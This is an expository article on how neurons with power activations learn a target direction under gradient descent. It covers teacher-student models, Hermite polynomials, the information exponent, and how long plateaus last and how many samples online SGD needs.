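# How neurons with power activations learn features: self-reinforcing growth, normalisation and the order of learning

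## A neuron, a target direction and a random start

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which responds to one direction in its input. Training adjusts those directions step by step until the network's outputs fit its data. In mathematical models of training, and in simulations of those models, a single neuron often develops in the same way. It starts with random weights, and its direction hardly changes for most of training. Then, in a comparatively short time, it turns almost all the way towards one direction that matters for the task.

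For a wide class of neurons, one feedback loop explains both why so little happens for so long and why the neuron ends up with that direction when another would have served equally well. The better a neuron already lines up with a direction, the faster training turns it further that way. At a random start in a space of many dimensions, a neuron barely lines up with any given direction, so the loop has very little to amplify.

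### What a neuron computes and how training changes it

The input x is a vector of d numbers, and the neuron has a vector w of d weights. The neuron multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products to get z = w·x, and applies a fixed activation function σ to give the output σ(z). For inputs of a given length, w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so the direction of w determines what the neuron detects, and σ determines how much a partial match counts.

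The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, often the squared difference between the two, averaged over the data. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights slightly downhill. The new w equals the old w minus η times the gradient, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can record every weight and gradient in this procedure. The obstacle to a theory is that so many of them interact.

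A standard simplification is to let the step size shrink towards zero. The jerky path of w then becomes a smooth curve, and the update rule becomes a differential equation called gradient flow, which is usually much easier to solve than a long sequence of finite steps. This loses some realism. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that an influential result about single neurons holds only for learning rates small enough to keep training close to gradient flow, and that training and gradient flow differ significantly in many practical settings.

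### A teacher with a known direction

To measure how far a neuron has turned towards the right direction, theorists need to know that direction, so they choose it themselves. They fix a vector v of length 1, draw inputs x at random, and compute each label from v·x alone, for instance y = f(v·x) plus some noise. This rule is called the "teacher". A "student" neuron σ(w·x) then trains on the inputs and labels without access to v, while the theorists track the direction of w. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, note that this model has several names, including teacher-student network and single-index model (the "index" is the number v·x).

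The vector v is the target direction, or feature. In an image classifier, it might correspond to a pattern of pixels that indicates a wheel or a headlight. A richer teacher can be a sum of several such terms, each with its own target direction and a strength a that sets how much the feature contributes to the label.

The set-up is deliberately artificial. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, which are simple enough to calculate and representative enough to be instructive. They also concede that each current nonlinear model captures only part of what networks do, and that no common framework unites these models.

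This artificial setup leaves far fewer things to track. Suppose that every input coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian, so that the inputs favour no direction, and that w has length 1. Then v is the only special direction, and only the angle between w and v can matter. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, show explicitly that when the student shares the teacher's activation, the average loss depends on a single number, even though it is a function of d weights.

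That number is the overlap, m = w·v/|w|, the cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and the target direction. It is 1 when the neuron points along v, 0 when it is perpendicular to v, and −1 when it points the opposite way. Ben Arous and colleagues also call it the latitude, with v at the north pole of a sphere and the perpendicular directions on the equator.

### Why a random start is nearly perpendicular

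If w has length 1 and a completely random direction, its overlap with v typically has size about 1/√d. To see why, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one runs along v. The direction of w is still completely random, and the overlap is now the first coordinate of w. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average.

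A starting overlap of 1/√d is 0.1 with d = 100 inputs, 0.01 with 10,000 (an angle of about 89.4 degrees) and 0.001 with a million. Weights are usually drawn from a Gaussian, which gives an overlap of the same size. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) writes this overlap as one Gaussian coordinate divided by the length of the whole vector, which is close to √d.

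Even a lucky neuron starts with only a small overlap with the target direction. According to *A statistical model for tensor PCA* (Montanari and Richard, 2014), the overlap of a random unit vector is approximately normal with variance 1/d, so its magnitude exceeds 1/√d about 32% of the time. In 10,000 dimensions, roughly one neuron in 44 starts above 0.02, and only about one in 3.5 million starts above 0.05. The best of a thousand neurons will typically start a little above 0.03, and proofs often cover only such lucky neurons, but no network of realistic width will contain one that starts at 0.5.

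Half of all neurons start with a negative overlap m. This is harmless for an even activation such as z², because w and −w give the same output. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, if the growth order is odd, a neuron that starts with a negative overlap moves to the equator, where m = 0. Most analyses avoid this case by assuming m > 0 at the start.

Bruna and Hsu call the region around the equator the "mediocrity zone". Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues show that the activation matters a great deal in this region and rather little once the neuron has left it. They trained single neurons in 3,000 dimensions by online SGD, a form of gradient descent that uses a new example at each step. Teacher and student had the same activation. They used 300,000 examples per run with z² and 90 million with z³ − 3z. In both cases almost all of the examples were used to reach a sizeable overlap, and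 the four runs with each activation took visibly different paths to it. For either activation, 1.5 million examples were ample when the neuron started at m = 0.5 instead, and the runs stayed close to one another.

### Power activations and the feedback loop

This happens because of how σ behaves near zero. A power activation with power q has the form σ(z) = z^q, at least for small z. Raising a small number to a higher power makes it much smaller. At z = 0.01, z, z², z³ and z⁴ equal 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, whereas at z = 1 they all equal 1.

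The slope of σ shrinks as well, and this matters more for training. In the simplest case, the input is exactly the target direction, x = v, the label is positive and the neuron has length 1, so z = w·v = m. By the chain rule, gradient descent adds a multiple of v to w, with size equal to the learning rate times the remaining error times the slope of σ at m. Early in training the neuron's output is close to zero, so the remaining error is roughly the whole label and hardly varies. The size of each step towards v is therefore roughly proportional to the slope, q·m^(q−1), which measures how sensitive the neuron already is to v.

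The table gives the size of that push at the typical starting overlap for 10,000 dimensions and at an overlap ten times as large, with the other factors set to 1. The last two columns divide the push by the current overlap, m, to give the relative growth rate.

| Activation | Push at m = 0.01 | Push at m = 0.1 | Push ÷ m at m = 0.01 | Push ÷ m at m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
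| z² | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| z³ | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| z⁴ | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

A higher power makes early growth slower in absolute terms, even though the growth is self-reinforcing. At m = 0.01 the push under z⁴ is 75 times weaker than under z³ and 5,000 times weaker than under z², and the ranking stays the same for every overlap below one half. Under z the overlap grows at a steady speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Under z² it grows by a steady percentage. From z³ upwards the relative growth rate itself rises with m, which produces the long wait followed by the quick turn. Under z³ the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes about as long as the whole climb from 0.02 to one half.

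The example uses copies of v as inputs. With Gaussian inputs, w·x is typically of size 1 even when m is tiny, so the small factor appears only after averaging over many inputs, and its exponent may differ from the power in the activation. Ben Arous and colleagues find that, under Gaussian inputs, plain z³ is in the easiest class along with z, the sigmoid and the common ReLU activation (zero for negative z, and z itself for positive z), whereas z³ − 3z has the long plateau.

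Montanari and Richard had studied the same feedback in an even simpler problem, one without neurons. They hide a unit vector v in a noisy tensor, an array of numbers with k indices, and try to recover it by repeatedly applying the tensor to a trial vector and rescaling the result. One application returns v multiplied by β·m^(k−1), plus a random vector of length about 1, where β is the signal-to-noise ratio and m is the trial vector's overlap with v. With three indices and 10,000 dimensions, a random trial vector typically has m² of about 0.0001. By their heuristic estimate, β must then be of order 100 before the step improves the alignment at all. With a weaker signal, a small overlap stays small. Noise can therefore overwhelm the feedback before the overlap has grown, which adds to the difficulty of the slow start.

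For networks with many neurons, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes the loop in words. Neurons that are better aligned at the start receive proportionally larger gradient updates, which strengthen their alignment further. As these neurons improve the network's predictions, the error shared by all the neurons shrinks. The less aligned neurons then receive a weaker signal, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, comes to dominate their updates. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about its trained networks. One piece of evidence for it is that only a few neurons in those networks end up strongly correlated with the target.

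The same loop may explain why a neuron settles on one feature rather than another of equal strength. A random neuron starts with small overlaps with all the target directions, and some are larger than others by chance. Under z³, an overlap 1.5 times as large produces a push 2.25 times as large, so a lead that arises by chance widens. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) proves that, in a model where neurons do not influence one another, each neuron converges to the target direction with which it had the largest overlap at the start.

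### Two lines of work

Two lines of research developed this picture. The first is high-dimensional inference, which studies how to recover a hidden structure with very many coordinates from noisy data. Montanari and Richard's tensor problem is an early example. Ben Arous and colleagues analysed it in a single framework with single-index models, phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that lose its sign), principal component analysis and mixtures of Gaussians, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reviews the later work on gradient-trained networks. The second line proves theorems about how two-layer networks learn features from data that imitate some properties of images. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give each class two features and use a smoothed ReLU, which is proportional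 to z^q near zero (they take q = 4) and linear further out, so that faint traces of irrelevant features barely affect the output. In their introductory example, the network learns only one of a class's two features; which one depends on the random initialisation, and both are equally likely. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) uses an activation of the same shape, the "Huberized" ReLU, and separately tracks how far neurons align with the signal and with the noise in individual training examples.

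Later papers combine these two lines of work. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, train a two-layer student on a two-layer teacher with many target directions. They prove that the student makes little progress on each direction for a long time, then learns it in a sharp transition. The direction's strength and its starting overlap with the closest neuron determine when that transition happens. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) uses what it calls "tensor power type" dynamics, in the tradition of the 2014 tensor problem, to show that neurons with a head start align with their target directions while nearly all the other overlaps stay small.

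## How the activation sets the growth equation

A neuron's early growth is proportional to m^(k−1), where k is the growth order. When the input is the target direction itself, an activation z^q gives k = q. Other inputs can give a much lower order. With z³, for example, k is 3 if the inputs contain the target direction, but 1 if the inputs are Gaussian and the teacher also uses z³. The orders differ because the two kinds of input use different parts of the activation curve.

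### Inputs that contain the feature

Allen-Zhu and Li model an image as a list of patches, each a vector of d numbers. A few patches contain a feature v of the image's class and have the form x = c·v + noise, where c > 0 measures how strongly the feature appears. A neuron applies its activation to every patch and adds up the results.

When a patch contains the feature, the activation's input is z = c(w·v) + w·noise. Allen-Zhu and Li make the noise weak enough that w·noise is typically smaller than c(w·v) at random initialisation. So z starts at about c(w·v), which is small. In this range, their smoothed ReLU equals z^q/(qϱ^(q−1)), where ϱ is the value of z above which the activation is linear.

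The growth equation follows in four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(w·x) with respect to w is σ′(w·x) times x, where σ′ is the slope of σ.
2. The component of x along v is about c, so the component of this gradient along v is about c·σ′(c(w·v)).
3. The slope of the smoothed ReLU near zero is (z/ϱ)^(q−1). Substituting z = c(w·v) turns the component into c^q (w·v)^(q−1)/ϱ^(q−1).
4. Gradient descent multiplies this by the remaining error on the example. For the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, the error is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

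Under gradient flow, this gives

d(w·v)/dt ≈ A·(w·v)^(q−1),

where A collects the factors that do not depend on w·v. It is the average over examples of (1 − p)/ϱ^(q−1) times the sum of c^q over the patches with the feature. Early in training, p hardly moves and neither does the length of w. A is then roughly constant, and the overlap m = w·v/|w| grows in proportion to m^(q−1). So k = q, and the choice q = 4 in Allen-Zhu and Li's main text gives growth of order 4.

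Growth also depends on the strength of the feature, c, raised to the power q. With q = 4, a feature that appears twice as strongly in a patch contributes 16 times as much to the neuron's growth along v. A feature with c = 1 in one patch contributes eight times as much as a feature with c = 1/2 in each of two patches. The power also limits the effect of weak features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a feature of one class can appear in images of other classes with a total weight of at most 0.4, and there it pushes the neuron away from v. With q = 4, this push is scaled by at most 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. It is also multiplied by the probability of a wrong class, which starts at roughly one divided by the number of classes.

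Growth stops reinforcing itself once c(w·v) passes ϱ, because the slope is 1 from there on. Growth ends when the network classifies the examples correctly and 1 − p shrinks. This model doesn't fix the length of w, and the random part of w is much longer than the part along v. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to v while the cosine m is still small, so w·v is more useful to track than m in this model.

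### Gaussian inputs and Hermite polynomials

A Gaussian input contains no clean copy of v. Its component along v is typically of size 1, but so are its components along the d − 1 other directions. If w has length 1, then

w·x = m(v·x) + √(1 − m²)·r,

where r is a standard Gaussian number independent of v·x. At m = 0.01, the target direction contributes about 0.01 to a sum of size 1. The values that reach the activation therefore spread over the whole range in which a Gaussian number usually falls, roughly from −2 to 2. How σ behaves on average over that range now matters more than its shape near zero.

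Hermite polynomials make such averages easy to compute. There is one for each degree, and the first few are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

If z is a standard Gaussian, the product of two Hermite polynomials of different degrees averages to zero, and the square of He_j averages to j!. Dividing He_j by √(j!) gives the normalised polynomial h_j, whose square averages to 1. Any activation σ that does not grow too fast is a sum of these normalised polynomials. The coefficient of h_j, called the Hermite coefficient of degree j, is the average of σ(z)h_j(z).

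The useful fact about them concerns two different directions. Write E for the average over inputs. If w and v both have length 1, then

E[h_i(w·x)·h_j(v·x)] = m^j if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

The proof starts from the sum of He_j(z)s^j/j! over all degrees j, which equals exp(sz − s²/2) for any number s. We multiply this series for z = w·x by the same series for u = v·x, with t in place of s. Because z and u are Gaussian with correlation m, exp(sz + tu) averages to exp(s²/2 + t²/2 + stm), so the product of the two series averages to exp(stm), the sum of (st)^j m^j/j!. This sum contains only equal powers of s and t, so polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Matching the coefficients of (st)^j shows that He_j(w·x)·He_j(v·x) averages to j!·m^j, which normalisation reduces to m^j.

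An average over d dimensions has become a power of one number.

### The equation for a single feature

Suppose the teacher has a single degree, so that y = a·h_k(v·x) with strength a > 0, and the neuron computes h_k(w·x) with w held at length 1. The simplest loss to use is the correlation loss, −y·h_k(w·x), which is low when label and output agree in sign and are both large. Its average is

L = −a·m^k.

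The slope of L with respect to m is −a·k·m^(k−1), so plain gradient descent would add a multiple a·k·m^(k−1) of v to w. That would also lengthen w. To keep the length fixed, we subtract the part of the update that points along w, which leaves v − m·w in place of v. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, use this corrected gradient, the spherical gradient, throughout. The component of v − m·w along v is 1 − m², and hence

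dm/dt = a·k·m^(k−1)·(1 − m²).

*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) obtains the same factor 1 − m² for a general loss by letting the step size of SGD on the sphere go to zero. For a target of degree 4, Ren and colleagues find that m² grows at a rate of about 8a·m⁴(1 − m²), which is the equation above with k = 4, written for m² instead of m.

The strength a multiplies the speed at every overlap, so doubling it halves every waiting time. The constant factor k comes from differentiating m^k and has little effect. All the feedback comes from the factor m^(k−1), which also makes the plateau long when k ≥ 3.

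The factor 1 − m² is the normalisation term for a single feature. It is the squared length of the part of v perpendicular to w, which is the only part w can still turn towards. At m = 0.01 it equals 0.9999, so it barely affects the plateau. It falls to 0.75 at m = 0.5 and 0.19 at m = 0.9. The overlap grows fastest at m = √((k−1)/(k+1)), which is about 0.71 for k = 3 and 0.77 for k = 4. Close to m = 1, the remaining gap 1 − m shrinks exponentially at rate 2ak. Bruna and colleagues write 1 − m instead of 1 − m². The two differ by a factor between 1 and 2 for positive m, which doesn't change the growth order. With several features, the normalisation term also couples their overlaps.

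The squared loss leads to the same equation, apart from a factor of 2. Expanding (y − σ(w·x))² gives the correlation term, a term with y² alone and a term with σ(w·x)² alone. For Gaussian inputs and a weight vector of length 1, the σ(w·x)² term has the same average in every direction, so it does not change the neuron's direction. The correlation loss is still popular in proofs because it splits into a separate term for each neuron of a network, as in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. However, *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) shows that for k ≥ 3, the two losses lead to different training times once the batch size is much larger than d^(k/2).

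The growth equation uses the average gradient, whereas online SGD uses one example at a time. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the random part of each step is larger than the average part early in training. But they prove that, for a suitably small learning rate, the time to reach a sizeable overlap scales as it does without the noise. The equation is therefore a good guide to the length of the plateau, even though individual runs do not follow its solution closely.

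### Why z³ starts at order 1 and z⁴ at order 2

A pure power is usually a weighted sum of several Hermite polynomials. For example, z³ = He₃(z) + 3He₁(z) and z⁴ = He₄(z) + 6He₂(z) + 3.

Suppose teacher and neuron both use z³. The two He₃ parts contribute 6m³ to the average product of label and output, and the two 3He₁ parts contribute 9m:

E[(w·x)³(v·x)³] = 6m³ + 9m.

The correlation loss is minus this average. Its downhill slope is 18m² + 9, so the overlap grows at the rate (18m² + 9)(1 − m²). At m = 0.01, the cubic part contributes 0.0018 to the slope and the linear part contributes 9. The early growth rate is therefore of order 1, with almost no feedback. Subtracting 3z from both the activation and the teacher leaves only the 0.0018, which makes the start about 5,000 times slower.

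The same calculation for z⁴ gives

E[(w·x)⁴(v·x)⁴] = 24m⁴ + 72m² + 9.

The constant 9 has zero slope, so the push comes from the other two terms and equals 96m³ + 144m. At m = 0.01, the degree-4 term contributes 0.000096 and the degree-2 term contributes 1.44. Early growth is therefore of order 2 and about 15,000 times faster than it would be with He₄ alone.

Higher powers behave in the same way. Every odd power has a nonzero He₁ component, and every even power from z² upwards has a nonzero He₂ component. So if the teacher and the neuron use the same pure power and the inputs are Gaussian, the growth order is at most 2.

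| Activation | Growth order if the input contains v | Average product for Gaussian inputs | Growth order for Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | m | 1 |
| z² | 2 | 2m² + 1 | 2 |
| z³ | 3 | 6m³ + 9m | 1 |
| z⁴ | 4 | 24m⁴ + 72m² + 9 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 1 (towards −v) | 6m³ | 3 |

The rows for z³ and z³ − 3z show opposite results because the two functions have different slopes. The degree-1 Hermite coefficient of a smooth activation equals its average slope over a standard Gaussian variable. The slope of z³ is 3z², which is 0 at z = 0 but averages 3. The slope of z³ − 3z is 3z² − 3, which is −3 at z = 0 but averages 0. Growth depends on the slope near zero when an input contains v with little noise, and on the average slope when inputs are Gaussian. The plateau is long when the relevant slope is zero.

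Results from one data model may therefore not carry over to the other. For example, an argument that relies on order-4 growth from z⁴ may hold for patches with weak noise but fail for Gaussian inputs, even with the same network.

### The information exponent

Ben Arous and colleagues generalised the growth order for Gaussian inputs by defining the information exponent. They consider problems in which the average loss depends on w only through the overlap m, so that L = φ(m) for some function φ. The information exponent is k if the first k − 1 derivatives of φ vanish at m = 0, the k-th derivative is negative there, and the next derivative is bounded. Near the equator, the loss is then a constant minus a multiple of m^k. Its downhill slope is proportional to m^(k−1), so the information exponent is the growth order.

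Ben Arous and colleagues show that if the teacher and neuron share an activation and the inputs are Gaussian, the average squared loss is 2Σc_j²(1 − m^j) plus a constant for the label noise, where c_j is the Hermite coefficient of degree j. The information exponent is therefore the lowest degree j ≥ 1 with a non-zero coefficient. Every term falls as the overlap m rises from 0 to 1, so the neuron cannot get stuck at an intermediate overlap.

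Common activations have low information exponents. The identity, the sigmoid, ReLU and z³ all have exponent 1, because an increasing function has a positive average slope. Both z² and |z| have exponent 2, because their slopes on the two sides of zero cancel. The k-th Hermite polynomial, He_k, has exponent k, so He_3 = z³ − 3z has exponent 3.

High-order growth with Gaussian inputs is thus a special case, in which the low-degree parts are missing. Symmetry can remove some of them. Ben Arous and colleagues give the example of finding v from a mixture of two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v. The exponent is 1 if one cluster is more common than the other and 2 if they are equally common, since v and −v then describe the same data. But this kind of symmetry only explains exponents up to 2. For a higher exponent, the problem must also lack the quadratic part. In the hidden-vector tensor problem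 with p indices, the average loss is by construction a constant minus a multiple of m^p, so the exponent is p.

Arnaboldi and colleagues define the exponent from the target alone, as the lowest degree in its Hermite expansion. This matches the definition based on the loss only if the neuron's activation also contains that degree, which they assume explicitly. If the teacher and neuron have different activations, the loss depends on the products of their Hermite coefficients, so a degree counts only if both activations contain it.

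A mismatch can therefore prevent a neuron from reaching the target direction, as well as slow it down. This happens with a target He₃(v·x) and a single ReLU neuron without a bias. ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2, so its Hermite expansion contains degree 1 and even degrees but not degree 3. As a result, the average product of label and output is zero at every overlap, and the average gradient never points towards v. Ben Arous and colleagues describe the same failure for a linear neuron and the target z² − 1, where the weight vector wanders around the sphere. They also give a case where the neuron turns only partway towards the target. If the degree-2 coefficients of teacher and neuron agree in sign and the degree-4 coefficients disagree, the loss can take the form m⁴ − m² plus a constant. This loss has information exponent 2, so the neuron leaves the equator without a long delay. But the loss is lowest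 at m = 1/√2, so the neuron stops 45 degrees from the target.

The inputs do not have to be exactly Gaussian. Bruna and colleagues replace the equation with an inequality, which requires the push to be at least a constant times (1 − m)(m − b)^(k−1) above a starting overlap of order 1/√d, where b is also of order 1/√d. They prove that this inequality is enough to give the familiar training times, and that it holds for a class of rotationally symmetric inputs and, with exponents up to 2, for some inputs close to Gaussian. The training procedure also matters. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) reports that the information exponent governs online SGD, while the generative exponent governs certain methods that reuse data.

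### When the overlap starts negative

A negative starting overlap is harmless for even k but can trap the neuron for odd k, because m^(k−1) is the only factor in the growth equation that can change sign.

If k is even, k − 1 is odd, so the push has the same sign as m. A negative overlap therefore approaches −1, which is as good as +1 because an even Hermite polynomial gives the same output for w and −w.

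If k is odd, m^(k−1) is never negative and the push always points towards v. For k = 1, the push does not vanish at m = 0, so a neuron on the wrong side crosses the equator and keeps moving towards v. For odd k of 3 and above, the push weakens as the neuron nears the equator. With k = 3, it is a hundred times weaker at m = −0.001 than at m = −0.01. Under gradient flow, a negative overlap therefore approaches zero but never crosses it. The noise in online SGD may carry a neuron across, but a proof of this needs a guarantee that there is enough noise along v. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, a neuron exactly on the equator could remain there forever.

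The signs of the Hermite coefficients also matter. Suppose the teacher and neuron have degree-k coefficients of opposite sign, for instance because the neuron's output weight is fixed at −1. For odd k, this only changes which half of the neurons can succeed. A neuron that computes −h₃(w·x) fits the target h₃(v·x) perfectly when w = −v, so it must start with a negative overlap. Arnaboldi and colleagues give the condition that the product of the two coefficients and the starting overlap must be positive, which happens with probability 1/2. For even k, opposite signs push the overlap m back towards 0 whether it starts positive or negative. In the example with degrees 2 and 4, Ben Arous and colleagues conclude that SGD does not reach a sizeable overlap in any polynomial number of steps.

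Ren and colleagues choose an even activation so that no neuron starts in the wrong half of the sphere. The problem is more severe with Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative z, so a neuron with a clearly negative w·v gets no gradient from patches dominated by v. But their network has many neurons for each class, so some almost certainly start with a positive w·v.

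## How long the plateau lasts, in time and in samples

While the overlap m is small, the factor 1 − m² is almost 1 and the growth equation becomes dm/dt = a·k·m^(k−1). This simpler equation has an exact solution for every growth order k, so we can calculate how long the plateau lasts under gradient flow. Online SGD takes longer because each step uses a single noisy example, and the noise forces the steps to be very small. For k ≥ 3, the small steps add more to the number of samples than the slow growth does.

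### Solving the growth equation

Dividing both sides by m^(k−1) and integrating from a starting overlap m0 > 0 gives

- m(t) = m0 + a·t for k = 1, a straight line;
- m(t) = m0·e^(2at) for k = 2, an exponential;
- m(t) = (m0^(−(k−2)) − a·k·(k−2)·t)^(−1/(k−2)) for k ≥ 3.

For k ≥ 3, the bracket shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at

T = 1/(a·k·(k−2)·m0^(k−2)),

where m(t) becomes infinite. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the formula must fail shortly before T, when 1 − m² is no longer close to 1. But by then the overlap is already sizeable, which makes T a good estimate of the escape time.

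The table shows the waiting times for a feature of strength a = 1. The entries for k = 1 and k = 2 are the time until m = 0.5, and those for k = 3 and k = 4 are T.

| Growth order | m0 = 0.01 (typical for d = 10,000) | m0 = 0.001 (typical for d = 1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 33 | 333 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 125,000 |

Restoring the factor 1 − m² hardly changes these figures. With m0 = 0.01, the time to reach m = 0.5 rises from 0.49 to 0.54 for k = 1 and from 1.96 to 2.03 for k = 2. For k = 3 and k = 4, this time stays within 2% of T.

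At a random start, m0 is about 1/√d, so the wait doesn't depend on the dimension d for k = 1, and it grows like log d for k = 2, √d for k = 3 and d for k = 4.

The wait also depends on the neuron's random initial overlap. In 10,000 dimensions, about 8% of neurons start with an overlap below 0.001 in absolute value, a tenth of the typical value. Such a start adds about 1.2 time units to the wait for k = 2, but makes the wait at least ten times as long for k = 3 and at least a hundred times as long for k = 4.

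Ren and colleagues prove a version of the escape-time formula for online SGD in a network with many features and an even growth order of at least 4. Their escape time, counted in steps, is T divided by the step size, except that *a* is multiplied by the square of the activation's degree-k Hermite coefficient. Until just before that time, m² stays below 1/√d, so m < 0.1 for d = 10,000. Just after it, m² is almost 1. This strongly supports the formula in the limit of large d, but gives weaker support for networks of ordinary size, because for k = 4 the theorem requires d to exceed a multiple of the sixteenth power of log d. If that multiple is 1, the condition holds only above about 10^29 dimensions.

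### Why the rise looks abrupt

For k ≥ 3, we can also write the solution as

m(t) = m0/(1 − t/T)^(1/(k−2)).

The overlap therefore first doubles after a fraction 1 − 2^(−(k−2)) of the escape time T, which is half of T for k = 3, three quarters for k = 4 and seven eighths for k = 5. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before for k = 3, and a quarter as long for k = 4.

With k = 4 and m0 = 0.01, the overlap reaches 0.02 at t = 938, 0.04 at t = 1,172 and 0.08 at t = 1,231. It reaches 0.5 only 19 time units later. With k = 2, every doubling takes 0.35 time units.

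The loss looks even flatter than the overlap, because it falls in proportion to m^k. At t = 1,231, after 98% of the wait, the overlap is eight times as large as at the start, but m⁴ is only about 0.00004, so the correlation loss has fallen by 0.004% of its eventual total. A plot of the loss alone therefore shows a flat line and then a sudden drop, even though the neuron turns towards the target direction throughout and the same equation holds before and during the drop.

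### Why noisy steps must be small

One unit of gradient-flow time corresponds to 1/η steps of size η. With one example per step, a plateau of length T takes about T/η samples. A larger η reduces this number, but there is a limit to how large η can be.

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) gives a short derivation of the limit. Let w have length 1, and let g be the downhill direction for a single example, with its component along w removed.

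1. The step produces w + η·g. Since g is perpendicular to w, the new vector has length √(1 + η²|g|²).
2. For a single example, g is roughly a number of size 1 times the input x, which has d coordinates of size about 1. Hence |g|² is about d.
3. Rescaling the weights to length 1 divides every component by √(1 + η²d), including the one along v. For small steps, this multiplies m by about 1 − η²d/2.
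4. On average, the component of g along v adds η·a·k·m^(k−1) to the overlap.

The average change in m per step is therefore about

η·a·k·m^(k−1) − η²·d·m/2.

The second term describes how noise reduces the alignment of w with v in high dimension. At every step, noise turns w slightly in a random direction, and almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to v. Gradient flow has no such term because the lost alignment is proportional to η² and the growth to η, so the loss becomes negligible relative to the growth as η goes to zero.

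Growth exceeds the loss only if the step size η is below 2a·k·m^(k−2)/d, where m is the overlap. For k ≥ 3, this limit is lowest at the start, when m is about 1/√d and the limit is about 2a·k·d^(−k/2). For k = 2, it is 4a/d at every overlap. For k = 1, it is lowest at the end of training, when it is of order 1/d. With d = 10,000 and a = 1, the largest usable step at the start is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for k = 2, 6 × 10⁻⁶ for k = 3 and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 4.

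Dividing the time on the plateau by the step size gives the number of samples:

| Growth order | Time on the plateau | Largest step | Samples | Samples for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1/d | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | log d | 1/d | d log d | 10⁵ |
| 3 | √d | d^(−3/2) | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | d | d^(−2) | d³ | 10¹² |

These orders of magnitude omit constant factors. For k ≥ 3, the time and the small steps contribute factors of d^((k−2)/2) and d^(k/2) respectively, and their product is d^(k−1).

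It might seem wasteful to keep the step this small, since the limit loosens as m grows. Damian and colleagues therefore consider a schedule that uses the best possible step at each overlap. The overlap then grows by about a²k²·m^(2k−3)/(2d) per step, and solving this equation for k ≥ 3 gives an escape after about

d/(a²·k²·(k−2)·m0^(2(k−2)))

steps. With m0 = 1/√d this is again of order d^(k−1). The schedule saves a constant factor, but it can't change the exponent, because the neuron spends most of its steps close to m0, where the limit is tightest.

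A second argument gives the same exponent without using rescaling. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, the average push along v at the start is about 0.0003 in units of η, while the random push along v from a single example is about 1. After n steps, the average pushes add up to 0.0003·n and the random ones to about √n. The average total overtakes the random total only after about 11 million steps, or d²/9. For general k, the number of steps is d^(k−1)/(a·k)². The step size cancels out of this comparison, so changing it cannot make the average total overtake the random total in fewer steps.

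In both arguments, the number of samples depends on a². If noise or other features keep the overall size of the labels fixed, halving a feature's strength doubles the time it takes to learn under gradient flow but quadruples the number of samples it needs under online SGD. Ren and colleagues obtain the same 1/a² scaling for the weakest feature their network has to learn.

An extremely small *a* can make a problem of order 1 harder than one of order 4. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* considers the target sin(u·x), where the vector u has length √d. The target's degree-1 Hermite coefficient is not zero, so its growth order can be 1, but the coefficient is only √d·e^(−d/2), or about 2·10^(−21) for d = 100. The paper proves that two-layer networks with a learning rate of at most 1/d make practically no progress on this target for e^(d^(1/3)) steps, a number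 that grows faster than any power of d. Sample counts such as d^(k−1) therefore rely on the assumption that the feature's strength does not shrink as d grows.

### The proved sample counts

Ben Arous and colleagues turned this picture into theorems. A random start with a positive overlap leads to m close to 1, with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows, if the number of samples is well above

- d for k = 1;
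- d(log d)² for k = 2;
- d^(k−1)(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

If the number of samples is well below d, d log d or d^(k−1) respectively, the overlap provably stays close to zero for the whole run. These lower bounds match the upper bounds up to powers of log d. The theorems also hold for non-Gaussian inputs, provided that the average loss falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient noise has the size used above, about 1 along v and √d overall.

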